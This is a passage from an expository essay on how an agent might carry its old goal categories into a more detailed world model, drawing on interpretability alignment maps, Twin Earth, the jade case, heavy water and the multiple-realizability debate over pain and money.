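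In the experiment with new names, the map for the untrained model failed and the one for the trained model still worked, which supports this proposal. (Sutter's team did learn most of the maps they looked for, so Geiger, Harding and Icard go too far when they write that reversible networks could not learn the maps that the theorem promises.) An agent also has good reason to insist on generalization, because it will have to value situations it has not yet met. But requiring generalization does not help it choose between switches a and b in the three-switch example, since both maps already work in every state.

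### Linear maps and spurious pathways

Researchers usually limit alignment maps to linear ones, which include rotations. The main argument for this limit is that later parts of a network can easily read linearly stored information. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful uses of linear maps in arithmetic, factual recall, sentiment and grammar. The Pythia results are also consistent with this limit, because the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training, while the most complex map was nearly perfect throughout.

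Some networks do store information non-linearly. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols can use the direction of an activation vector to encode a symbol and the vector's magnitude to encode the symbol's position. A linear map would miss this. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no variable stored non-linearly in a large pretrained language model, so linear storage is a reasonable working assumption for such models. Sutter and colleagues also lean towards this assumption but admit they cannot justify it formally. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that even these maps had learned part of the task.

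A perfect score with a linear map can also be misleading about what a network stores. In the 2023 paper on distributed alignment search, Geiger and colleagues studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A rotation located a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with 100 percent accuracy. A second rotation split that variable into separate records of the two words, with up to 98 percent accuracy, so the variable was mostly a record of the words rather than of the relation between them. The same test on the matching network failed to split the match variable, which is better evidence that this network stores the relation itself.

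In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that linear maps can find variables that a network does not use. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are". Some direction in its activations, a weighted combination of neurons, controls whether the next verb is plural. They then add a neuron that is −1 if the subject of the sentence is a man and +1 if it is a woman, with no outgoing connections. The model behaves as before, but a 45-degree rotation can mix the idle neuron with the direction that controls the verb.

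Suppose "the man" and "the woman" both have the value −0.5 in that direction, and positive values produce a plural verb. If we swap one of the mixed coordinates from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the value rises to 0.5 and the model writes "are". The swap makes the verb seem to depend on gender, though it never does. Ordinary outputs would reveal the mistake in this example, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman" when nothing is swapped. But the researchers also found such spurious variables in pretrained models, in verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient.

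### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without choosing one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. If a network's variants resemble the other network about as often as they resemble the original, the two networks probably share an interpretation. The resulting score, congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

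They first tried it on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They made 100 networks for each of six methods, four that sort the list and two that count. Networks with the same method had high congruity. The average was 0.43 between different sorting methods and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely the methods were related. On the task of predicting who receives an object, congruity was high within the Pythia family and within the GPT-2 family, but averaged only 0.13 between them. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this task.

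This approach suggests that some of the different circuits are not really distinct. Two circuits that differ only in parts that do not matter can implement the same interpretation, and some of the 85 XOR circuits may be related in this way. But two algorithms that both fit one network are not equivalent if another network implements only one of them. Congruity also compares whole networks, so an agent could use it to learn that its old and new models work the same way without learning which part of the new model represents the lamp.

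## What does a word like "water" or "jade" cover once its microstructure is known?

Ordinary words raise the same problem as neural networks, but with words people have already faced it many times. English speakers used "water" for centuries before chemists found out what the liquid consists of, and then had to fit the old word to a world of molecules, ions and isotopes. Since the 1970s, philosophers of language have argued about whether chemists discovered what the word had covered all along or speakers chose what it would cover.

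### Twin Earth

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H2O. Its chemical formula is long, so Putnam shortens it to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can distinguish it from water by looking at it or drinking it. The inhabitants speak English and call it "water". The argument concerns the year 1750, when nobody on either planet knew the chemistry:

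1. Oscar, a typical speaker on Earth, and his counterpart on Twin Earth can have the same beliefs, feelings and thoughts about what they call "water".
2. Oscar's word covers H2O but not XYZ, and his counterpart's word covers XYZ but not H2O.
3. What is in a speaker's head therefore does not determine, on its own, what the word covers.

The second step needs defending, because Oscar would have called a glass of XYZ "water". Putnam's defence starts with how people explain the word, which is by pointing to a glass and saying that this liquid is called water. Anything else then counts as water if and only if it is the same liquid as the sample, provided that the sample is the same liquid as most of what speakers call "water". If the glass turns out to contain gin, the definition no longer applies and a fallback condition takes its place.

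Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take a lot of research, and later research can reverse the answer. On this view, Oscar would have been wrong to call XYZ "water" in 1750, and a chemist who refused to call it that a century later would not have changed the word's meaning.

Speakers also rely on each other to settle what a word covers. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but holds that "elm" still covers only elms when he uses it. If he is right, an agent can't always find out what its old goal covered by studying its old model. It may need to know which samples the old term applied to and how others used it.

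Saul Kripke developed a related view at about the same time. *Are Natural Kind Terms Special?* explains that Kripke held that words such as "gold", "tiger" and "water" work like names. He called them rigid designators, meaning they refer to the same thing in every possible situation. If water is in fact H2O, nothing else could have been water, however similar it looked.

Haukioja, discussing Nathan Salmon's analysis of the argument, points out that this conclusion also needs the premise that being the same substance consists in having the same chemical structure. Neither the theory of reference nor the laboratory finding supplies that premise. Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's claims about necessity and essences, and *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that without those claims, Putnam's view no longer supports his own verdict about Twin Earth.

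Putnam also let purposes influence translation. In *Comment on Fodor's 'Cognitive Science and the Twin Earth Problem'* (Putnam, 1982), he writes that he would translate the Twin Earth word as "water", and that he would decide whether to add a footnote about XYZ based on why he was translating.

### One sample belongs to many kinds

The stuff in the glass is H2O, but it is also a liquid, a drink, a hydrogen compound and a sample of the local tap water. Pointing at it does not show which of these kinds the speaker means. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to pick out the sample as a member of one particular kind. Saying "this liquid" narrows the choice, but taken strictly it excludes ice and steam, which are also H2O. The speaker could add more description, but then what the word covers would depend partly on what the speaker has in mind,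 which is the kind of view Putnam was attacking.

The three-switch example has the same problem. Suppose someone taught the agent the word "ON" by example, and all three switches were at 1 whenever the teacher said "ON" and at 0 whenever the teacher said "OFF". Unlike the transition probabilities, these samples rule out the maps on which ON means a = 0 or b = 0. But every sample fits "a is 1" and "b is 1" equally well. The agent can learn from the lessons which one "ON" means only if the teacher labelled a sample in which a and b differ.

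"Same liquid" can be read in further ways because a glass of water is not quite a collection of unchanging H2O molecules. In pure water at room temperature, about two molecules in a billion have split into ions, and the molecules constantly exchange hydrogen atoms.

Hydrogen comes in several isotopes, which are atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. About 150 in every million hydrogen atoms in nature are deuterium, which has one neutron where ordinary hydrogen has none. Heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, freezes at 3.8°C, is about 11 percent denser than ordinary water, and kills mammals if it replaces about half of the water in their bodies. Whether it is the same liquid as the sample depends on whether being the same liquid requires having the same isotopes.

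*Dwatery ocean* (Massimi 2012) describes a disagreement among philosophers of chemistry over whether heavy water is water. Paul Needham classifies substances by their large-scale thermodynamic behaviour, which makes heavy water a separate substance. Robin Hendry defends classification by microstructure and points out that atomic weight is a poor guide to chemical behaviour, since isotopes of two different elements can weigh the same. The periodic table follows atomic number, the number of protons, and on that basis heavy water is a kind of water. Both standards are scientifically respectable, so an agent that classifies by microstructure still has to decide which microstructural differences matter.

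Impurities raise a similar question, because almost nothing that people call water is pure. Putnam suggested that a liquid counts as water if it contains less than 20 percent impurities. Joseph LaPorte objected that the Great Salt Lake contains 28 percent, more than a jellyfish, a tomato or a human infant. A limit high enough to include the lake would also count the infant as water, and jellyfish and tomatoes are already under the 20 percent limit.

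### Two minerals with one name

Jade is a real case of two substances that people have treated as one. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium. The American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* reports that the geologist A. G. Werner named nephrite in 1780, after studying the traditional Chinese carving stone. In 1863 the chemist Augustin Damour analysed a Chinese carving made of a slightly harder stone, found that the stone was a different mineral and named it jadeite. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* reports that the looting of Beijing's Summer Palace by British and French armies in 1860 had brought many jade objects to Europe. Both minerals kept the name "jade".

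Putnam explained this by saying that Chinese speakers had applied their word to both minerals from the beginning, so the samples that fixed its use included both. LaPorte disputes this history in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*. According to Metapsychology's review of the book, the Chinese had worked with nephrite alone for thousands of years before they encountered jadeite. In LaPorte's account, as described in the blog post *contra to putnams twin earth* (2009), a large shipment of jadeite reached China near the end of the eighteenth century, and buyers recognised by touch that it was not the stone they knew. They called it "new jade", and in time both stones came to count as jade.

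If LaPorte's history is right, speakers did not follow the rule that Putnam attributes to them. All of their original samples were nephrite, they knew that the new stone was different, and they extended the word to it anyway. They may not all have done so at once. The Qing scholar Ji Yun, quoted in *From Baoshi to Fei Cui*, remarked that the Burmese stone cost far more than "genuine jade", which suggests that some people still did not call it genuine jade.

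Europeans first used their word for a stone from the New World. By the mid-seventeenth century the New World sources had disappeared, and Europeans transferred the name to the stone in carvings arriving from China. In 1881 Damour found that the original Mesoamerican stone was the same mineral as Burmese jadeite. So a rule that followed only the first samples would restrict the Chinese word to nephrite and the European word to jadeite, and neither would correctly translate the other. Putnam's rule avoids this by considering most of what speakers call by the name, but then what the word covers changes as the trade in the two stones changes.

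(The philosopher Jaegwon Kim has also used jade, to argue that a category with two such realizers supports no laws of its own.)

### Discovery or decision?

LaPorte generalizes from cases like jade. He thinks the earlier use of "fish" was too vague to make the sentence "Whales are mammals and not fish" true or false, and that scientists made it true by refining the word. On the usual account, scientists discovered that it was true. In *Chemical Kind Term Reference and the Discovery of Essence* (LaPorte, 2009), he rejects the discovery account for "water" as well.

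LaPorte's main chemical example is Deuterium Earth, an imaginary planet whose ocean consists of heavy water. Speakers who met this liquid could have called it "dwater" and denied that it was a kind of water. Chemists do count heavy water as water, but LaPorte thinks nothing in the earlier use of "water" required them to.

Massimi objects that the two choices are not equally good. A useful kind term has to be projectible, meaning that findings about some members of the kind support predictions about the rest. She argues that "dwater" fails this test unless we assume that deuterium content determines what the word covers, the sort of assumption LaPorte wanted to avoid. She adds that heavy water is so scarce in nature that people on Earth had no ordinary sample to point to and name as something other than water. Producing one mole of heavy water takes at least 8,000 moles of natural water.

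Massimi's objection works well against the idea that chemists could have drawn the line anywhere. But whether a grouping is projectible depends on what we want to predict. Grouping heavy water with ordinary water makes sense for predicting which compounds a liquid will form, but not for predicting what is safe to drink every day. Massimi finds LaPorte's account more successful in biology, where rival schools classify species and larger groups by different principles.

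Mark Wilson's *Predicate Meets Property* (1982) describes people who make such a choice without noticing it. The inhabitants of an isolated island have a word for birds and have never seen an aeroplane. If they first see one flying overhead, they call it a bird. If they first find one crashed in the forest, with its crew camped around it, they call it a house and would later deny that aeroplanes are birds. In both cases they think they are using the word as they always have. Their earlier use of the word is the same in both cases, and only the way they first encounter an aeroplane differs.

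An agent that extends its old categories one case at a time runs this risk. Two such agents with the same goal and the same final world model could end up valuing different things because they met the new cases in different orders. Someone who controlled which cases an agent saw first could also influence what it valued.

### A word that covers two quantities in part

Hartry Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, rejects the assumption that an old word must have meant one thing or the other. The example is Newton's use of "mass". Modern physics has two quantities that could correspond to it. One is rest mass, m₀, which is the same for every observer. The other is relativistic mass, which increases with speed v according to

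m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. At 60 percent of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25 percent greater than rest mass. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the difference is only about five parts in a billion, so nothing in Newton's practice showed which quantity he was talking about.

Field says that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both relativistic mass and rest mass. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false otherwise.

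| Sentence | As relativistic mass | As rest mass | Field's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun has more mass than the Earth | True | True | True |
| Speeding an object up reduces its mass | False | False | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | True | False | Neither |
| Mass is the same for every observer | False | True | Neither |

Newton accepted the last two sentences, but no single quantity makes both true. Field's account explains how most of what Newton said about mass can still be true.

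If the old word "ON" partially denotes both "a is 1" and "b is 1", then "the lamp is ON" is true when both switches are at 1, false when both are at 0, and neither true nor false in the other four of the eight states. This describes the agent's situation more accurately than choosing one switch at random. But the agent needs a utility for every state, and Field's account doesn't provide one for those four. Averaging the two maps gives ½ there, but choosing to average is a further decision about how to treat the ambiguity.

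### What people call water

Putnam's argument depends on the judgment that XYZ is not water, and most philosophers long assumed that nearly everyone shared it. Meanwhile, psychologists had begun to test a related claim, that people call a liquid "water" because of the H2O in it. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates. The students estimated that tea was 91 percent H2O and salt water only 83 percent, yet they would call salt water, but not tea, a kind of water. How typical a liquid seemed as an example of water depended more on its importance in human life than on its estimated H2O content.

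Barbara Abbott replied that coffee and tea are water, and that people call them "coffee" and "tea" only because those names are more informative. Noam Chomsky held instead that whether a liquid is water depends partly on its source and function.

*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* (Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues, 2025) repeated Malt's experiments in Italy and compared chemists with laypeople. The table shows how much H2O the participants thought various liquids contained.

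| Group | Liquids called "water": average and range | Other liquids: average and range |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% (46–82%) | 51% (26–82%) |
| Chemists | 96% (85–99.5%) | 68% (6–96%) |

The ranges overlap even for chemists, so no cut-off for H2O content would separate the liquids they call water from the others. In another experiment, some participants rated how typical each kind of water was, and others rated how important it was in human life. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists. H2O content explained almost nothing for laypeople and added only slightly to the prediction for chemists. But chemists were more willing than laypeople to agree that things like river water are "only partly water". They seem to use a stricter idea of water when someone asks about composition, and the ordinary one the rest of the time.

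These experiments varied the amount of H2O but didn't include a liquid that looks like water and contains no H2O. Tobia, Newman and Knobe tested that case in 2020, along with imaginary versions of gold and tigers, in *Water is and is not H2O*. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed a comprehension check. Each person read one story and chose one of three statements: that the thing is a member of the kind, that it is not, or that it is a member in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, is not.

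| Case | Is and is not | Is | Is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, same appearance | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger, same appearance | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water, same appearance | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Water, different appearance | 15% | 4% | 81% |

Only a quarter of the people who read Putnam's own case agreed with him that the liquid was simply not water. Most people gave that answer when the liquid also looked different from water, so appearance clearly affected their judgment.

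Judgments also depended on context. In another experiment, 456 people rated whether the imaginary thing belonged to the kind. They were less inclined to agree that it did when a university had to supply water for a science test than when a town restricted home-made pools of water. The same pattern appeared for genetically modified salmon, both online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale.

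Tobia and colleagues think that people use two separate criteria, one for deep causal properties and one for appearance. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon, in *Ambiguous Reference*, similarly argue that the meaning of a kind term shifts with the conversation. But the evidence for two criteria is weaker than the first table suggests. In a follow-up, different people rated the two halves of the "is and is not" statement separately. Among the 92 who read a story in which the thing had the familiar appearance, average agreement was 4.73 for the "is" half and 4.39 for the "is not" half, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues accept that some people may have chosen the combined statement because they thought the case was borderline, as someone might say a man of average height is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense.

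Results from other experiments are mixed. In three experiments in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found that both appearance and underlying structure matter, and that membership is a matter of degree, increasing with a sample's similarity to familiar ones. *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) presented stories like Putnam's to 600 people, using three different sets of questions. Their answers fitted the view that only underlying structure counts and did not support the two-criteria view. Part of the disagreement may come from the answer options, since people can't say "in a sense" unless the question allows it.

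Culture also seems to play a part. Mazzuca and colleagues cite a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and others, in which Indian and Indonesian participants relied on underlying structure less than Americans did in a story about a water-like liquid, but more in a story about lemons.

In *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, Martí questions what experiments with invented stories measure. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021) recommends studying how people use kind terms instead of asking for their intuitions, and concludes that no single theory fits all such terms. That conclusion seems a good reason for an agent not to choose one rule for all its old categories.

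### Four rules for an old category

The cases suggest four ways to carry an old category into a more detailed model. An agent can include whatever shares the underlying structure of the original samples, as Putnam recommends. It can go by surface role, so that whatever looks and behaves like water counts as water. It can keep all the realizers it has found in the category, as speakers did with jade. Or it can split the category and treat each realizer as a separate kind, as mineralogists did when they named nephrite and jadeite.

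Suppose an agent's old goal assigns a value of 1 to having water and 0 to having none, and the agent can now obtain ordinary water, XYZ or heavy water.

| Rule | Ordinary water | XYZ | Heavy water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples' structure, ignoring isotopes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Samples' structure, counting isotopes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Surface role, for a garden fountain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surface role, for daily drinking | 1 | 1 | 0 |
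| Keep all three realizers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Split the category | New value needed | New value needed | New value needed |

The agent needs a record of the samples to follow the structure, and it must decide which differences between them count. It needs to know what the water was for to follow the surface role, which may have included things nobody thought to mention, such as being harmless in large amounts. Keeping all the known realizers gives the same values in this table as the fountain version of the surface rule, but only the surface rule would also cover a fourth water-like liquid.

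A split is the only option that requires the agent to change its coarse model, because one old state becomes three and U has no values for the new ones. Giving all three the old value would have the same effect as keeping the realizers together, so a split matters only if the agent has a reason to value the parts differently. The Chinese jade trade had such a reason, since buyers came to call both stones jade but paid far more for jadeite.

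## Can one kind have many different physical realizers?

Speakers kept one word for jadeite and nephrite, but scientists also want a category to support laws and predictions. Philosophers disagree about whether a category can do so when its members are physically very different, and most of their argument concerns pain. The question matters for translating goals because many things people seek or avoid, such as health, money and pain, seem to be multiply realizable, meaning that physically different things can realize the same higher-level kind.

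### Pain in mammals and octopuses

In the 1950s, several philosophers proposed that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967, points out that pain would then have to be a single physical-chemical state that every creature in pain is in and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share it, as would any aliens that can feel pain.

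Putnam allows that evolution might have produced the same physical state each time, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory covers all mental states, so a single exception would refute it. Putnam thinks an exception is overwhelmingly likely. Hunger, for example, may have different physical counterparts in a mammal and an octopus.

Putnam suggests instead that pain is a functional state, which we identify by its causes and effects. The description takes the form of a probabilistic automaton, a table that gives the probabilities of a creature's next state and its movements for each present state and sensory input. Neurons could realize such a table, and so could other materials. (Putnam adds that everything is such an automaton under some description, a remark that anticipates his later theorem about rocks.)

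A defender of the older theory could still define pain as "this mammal state or that octopus state", and so on. Putnam dismisses this move as ad hoc but doesn't explain what is wrong with it.

### Fodor's two rows

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argues against the view that all sciences reduce to physics. Suppose it is a law of economics that situations of kind S₁ bring about situations of kind S₂. To reduce this law to physics in the strict sense, we need a law that matches S₁ with a physical kind P₁, another that matches S₂ with a physical kind P₂, and a law of physics by which P₁ brings about P₂. The two matching laws, called bridge laws, in effect define a coarse-graining map whose cells must be kinds that physicists already recognise.

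Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the principle that bad money drives out good, because people spend the money they value less and keep the rest. People can pay with strings of shell beads, with dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. A physical description that covered all payments would be a long "or" statement that had to include every form of money that could ever exist. Fodor says it would be "an accident on a cosmic scale" if money turned out to match a physical kind.

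Fodor draws the alternative as a diagram with two rows. In the top row, an arrow runs from S₁ to S₂. The bottom row lists physical states under each: P₁ or P₂ or … or Pₙ under S₁, and P₁* or P₂* or … or Pₙ* under S₂. Arrows representing laws of physics run from states in the left-hand list to states in the right-hand list. If a state on the left leads to a state that is not in the right-hand list, the economic law has an exception, but no law of physics does.

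Fodor argues that the bottom row as a whole is not a law. It is a law that sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and that friction causes heat, but it is not a law that either sunlight on plants or friction causes either carbohydrates or heat. Fodor counts a category as a kind if it appears in a science's laws, so money can be a kind in economics even though its physical counterpart is not a kind in physics. He admits that this makes the notion of a kind depend on that of a law, which is equally unclear, and that he doesn't know how to escape the circle.

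### Kim's argument from jade

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, grants that pain has many realizers but draws a very different conclusion:

1. A law must be projectible, so observed cases have to support predictions about new ones.
2. "Jade is green" fails this test. If the millions of green samples on record all turned out to be jadeite, they would tell us nothing about nephrite.
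3. Pain resembles jade. By natural law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of several physical states, such as N₁ in humans, N₂ in reptiles or N₃ in Martians.
4. Regularities about pain hold because of what these physical states do. If sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, the reason lies in the wiring of human brains.
5. Evidence from humans therefore gives us no reason to expect the same of Martians, and pain in general is not a scientific kind.
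6. Scientists should study human pain, reptile pain and Martian pain separately, and may be able to reduce each of them to physics.

Block's *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (1996) illustrates the second step with a medical example. Suppose ibuprofen has helped 50,000 people with arthritis. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus". If their cases confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm that it helps people with lupus, about whom the records contain nothing. Using "or" does not by itself cause this problem, since we can describe any emerald as "an African or non-African emerald". Kim's point is that emeralds from different places are similar enough to support predictions about each other, while jadeite and nephrite are not.

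Kim also argues from causal powers that pains with different realizers belong to different kinds. He assumes that scientific kinds group things with similar causal powers, and that an instance of pain has exactly the powers of the physical state that realizes it.

This is a problem for Fodor, because pain and the long "or" statement that applies to exactly the same creatures are either both projectible or both unprojectible. If both are projectible, it is unclear why we should not use the "or" statement to reduce psychology to physics.

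Kim accepts that creatures feel pain, and he compares pain to tables, which exist although there are no laws about tables as such. But his argument could split pain into a great many kinds. If people's brains differed enough, each person would need a separate one, and Block, whose first name is Ned, extends this to "Ned-pain-now". Kim grants this in principle, but he expects members of a species to be similar enough for neuroscientists to generalise about them.

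### Why unlike realizers may behave alike

Fodor's original paper already contains a partial reply. Any two things, however physically different, share countless properties, and laws may connect some of these. If economists split money into as many kinds as it has physical forms, their laws would have no exceptions, but only because no generalisations would be left to state.

That is a good reason to keep money as a category, but it doesn't explain why such different things should obey the same law. In a later reply to Kim, Fodor asked the question that Loewer (2009) takes as his title, *Why is there anything except physics?*, and admitted that he could not answer it.

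Block explains in two parts why different physical realizers of one kind may have a good deal in common. The first is what he calls the Disney Principle. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but the laws of nature allow only some structures to do so. The second is that natural selection, learning and deliberate design all favour certain effects. For example, eyes have evolved more than once, and every eye needs a transparent material and some way to keep the information in the light intact.

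How far we can project depends on what we are predicting. Roger Shepard found that the tendency of people and animals to extend a response from one stimulus to another declines roughly exponentially with the distance between the stimuli in an abstract psychological space. This held for pigeons seeing colours and for people hearing Morse code, and Shepard showed that a good engineer would design a creature to follow the same curve. Block expects the next evolved creature we examine to follow it too.

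He doesn't expect this of some other facts about human perception. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain from old dental work when their sinuses expanded. People who have lost a hand may feel a touch on the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the brain areas for the hand and the cheek are next to each other. These effects depend on human anatomy, so a creature with a different nervous system probably wouldn't have them.

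Block concludes that kinds are "relative and graded". Perception, for example, is a good kind for predicting how creatures generalise but a poor one for predicting phantom sensations. This is a strong answer to Kim because it removes the assumption that pain must be projectible either for every purpose or for none. But Block concedes that nobody knows how tightly the laws of nature restrict the realizers of thought or pain, so how much those realizers have in common is still an open empirical question.

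### What an "or" statement leaves out

*The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism* (Sober, 1999) defends the use of "or" statements in laws and explanations. If every state in Fodor's left-hand list leads to a state in the right-hand list, the economic law follows, and Sober thinks this derivation explains the law. Even the law that water boils above 100°C is in a sense a list, covering 101°C, 102°C and so on. Sober holds that choosing between the breadth of general explanations and the depth of detailed ones is a matter of taste.

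The details matter most when the realizers have different effects. If a higher-level state P has two realizers, A₁ and A₂, the probability of an outcome Q is a weighted average:

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P).

Sober imagines that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. The overall risk to smokers then depends on how common each carcinogen is and may be wrong for every individual smoker.

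The three-switch example shows the same effect. An agent that cannot choose between switches a and b might accept both, as the jade trade did, so that the lamp is ON if at least one is 1.

| Realizer of ON | Long-run share of ON states | Probability of ON at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Both a and b are 1 | 1/3 | 0.99 |
| Only a is 1 | 1/3 | 0.91 |
| Only b is 1 | 1/3 | 0.91 |

The average is about 0.94, which is wrong for all three realizers and doesn't match the old lamp's 0.9. The lamp would also stay OFF with probability 0.81 instead of 0.9. So the combined category fits the old model worse than either switch does alone.

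Sober reports another complaint, that a list doesn't describe what its members have in common. Pineapples and prime numbers, for example, aren't alike just because each is "a pineapple or a prime number". Sober answers that describing a pattern is different from explaining it. An agent with an old goal still needs the description, though, because a list of realizers lets it value everything on the list but not decide whether something new belongs there.

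### The pigeon that pecks at red

Causal tests can show when it is safe to ignore the differences between realizers. In the standard example, which Stephen Yablo introduced in 1992 and The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) retells, a pigeon named Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. She pecks at a scarlet target. Yablo says the target's being red caused the peck and its being scarlet did not, because "scarlet" is too specific. Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. A cause is proportional to its effect if it is neither too specific nor too general.

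James Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance gives a more exact test. Let X be the coarse variable, such as whether the target is red, and let Y be the finer detail, such as its shade. Y is irrelevant to an effect E, given X, if changing X can change E, but

Pr(E | do(X = x, Y = y))

is the same for every y that is compatible with x. Shade passes this test for pecking. The "at least one switch" lamp fails it, because even when we know that the lamp is ON, the probability that it will stay ON depends on which switches are at 1. But if ON means a = 1, then b and c are irrelevant to whether it stays ON, and if ON means b = 1, then a and c are. Both of the agent's original candidates pass.

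The test permits a coarse description but doesn't require one, since someone who knows the exact shade can predict the peck just as well. *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality* argues that anyone defending the higher-level sciences' autonomy from physics should not rely on proportionality.

### Two corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that people had been too quick to call things multiply realizable. He counts two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, as one realizer, because both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork and the difference between them is irrelevant. A waiter's corkscrew, with its single lever, and a corkscrew with two wings do differ in how they remove corks. But there is little to say that applies to both, except that they remove corks, which is true by definition.

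Shapiro turns this into a dilemma. If the realizers of a kind differ only in irrelevant ways, the kind is not multiply realized, and a lower-level science can account for it. If they differ in relevant ways, they are different kinds, with no interesting laws in common. Shapiro (2004) concludes that multiple realizability is much less obvious than most philosophers assume.

Rosenberg (2001) objects that Shapiro overlooks natural selection, the main source of multiple realization in nature. Selection favours whatever has the right effects, regardless of structure, so it tends to produce realizers that differ in relevant ways. Rosenberg therefore thinks Shapiro's way out of the dilemma leads back to the conclusion that such kinds have no laws.

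Shepard's curve is some evidence against that conclusion, because it is a law that people had to discover and that covers both pigeons and humans. Shapiro could reply that pigeon and human brains must share whatever produces the curve. Which physical differences are relevant also depends on the effect in question. A magnet picks up ordinary steel but not aluminium, so the two metals are different realizers for someone who stores corkscrews on a magnetic strip.

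### Ferrets, pigments and memory

Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, builds relevance into the definition, which requires "more than one relevantly different physical realizer". In a 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro set four conditions for saying that two things realize one kind differently:

1. One science, such as psychology, puts them in the same kind.
2. Another science, such as neuroscience, puts them in different kinds.
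3. The features that separate them in the second science are among those that make them members of the same kind in the first.
4. The differences between them do more than mirror variation that the first science already recognises within the kind.

The two metals fail the third condition, and some cases from the study of colour vision fail the fourth. People with normal colour vision can have slightly different versions of the pigment that responds to red light, with peak sensitivities a few nanometres apart. But these people also match colours slightly differently, so the physical difference is accompanied by a psychological one.

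In a more dramatic case, researchers in Mriganka Sur's laboratory rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets learned to respond to light through this pathway, though they saw less sharply through it. The rewired area had developed cells that respond to lines at particular angles, much as the normal visual area does. Polger and Shapiro argue against treating this as the same kind of vision with a new realizer. They say that the similarities between the two areas count against calling the realizer different, and that the remaining differences go with a difference in vision.

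Memory is another disputed case, because different animals may store memories in different types of nerve cell. John Bickle replies that fruit flies, sea slugs and mice all use much the same molecular pathway to form lasting memories. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argue more broadly that philosophers describe mental states coarsely and brain states finely, which makes one mental state seem to have many realizers. With a coarser description of the brain, there might be only one. The number of realizers therefore depends partly on which detailed model an agent adopts.

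### Is all pain equally bad?

Suppose an agent's old goal gives −1 to a creature in pain and 0 to one that is not. Its new model distinguishes human pain from octopus pain. The figures below are invented.

| Outcome | If a human is in pain | If an octopus is in pain |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids the place where it was hurt | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A certain drug stops the pain | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If humans and octopuses each avoid the place with probability 0.1 when they have not been in pain, then pain passes Woodward's test for predicting avoidance, and observations of humans would be a good guide to whether octopuses avoid it. For predicting the effect of the drug, pain fails the test, and the agent needs separate categories for human and octopus pain. Neither set of predictions is the correct one to use in general, so whether human and octopus pain are the same kind depends on what the agent is predicting.

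Splitting the category to choose a treatment doesn't commit the agent to valuing the two pains differently. If it has one dose of the drug and values the pains equally, it should treat the human, because the expected benefit is 0.8 for the human and 0.1 for the octopus. It should treat the octopus only if it considers octopus pain more than eight times as bad as human pain. The table doesn't support any particular ratio, and neither does Kim's argument, since two pains could belong to different scientific kinds and still be equally bad.

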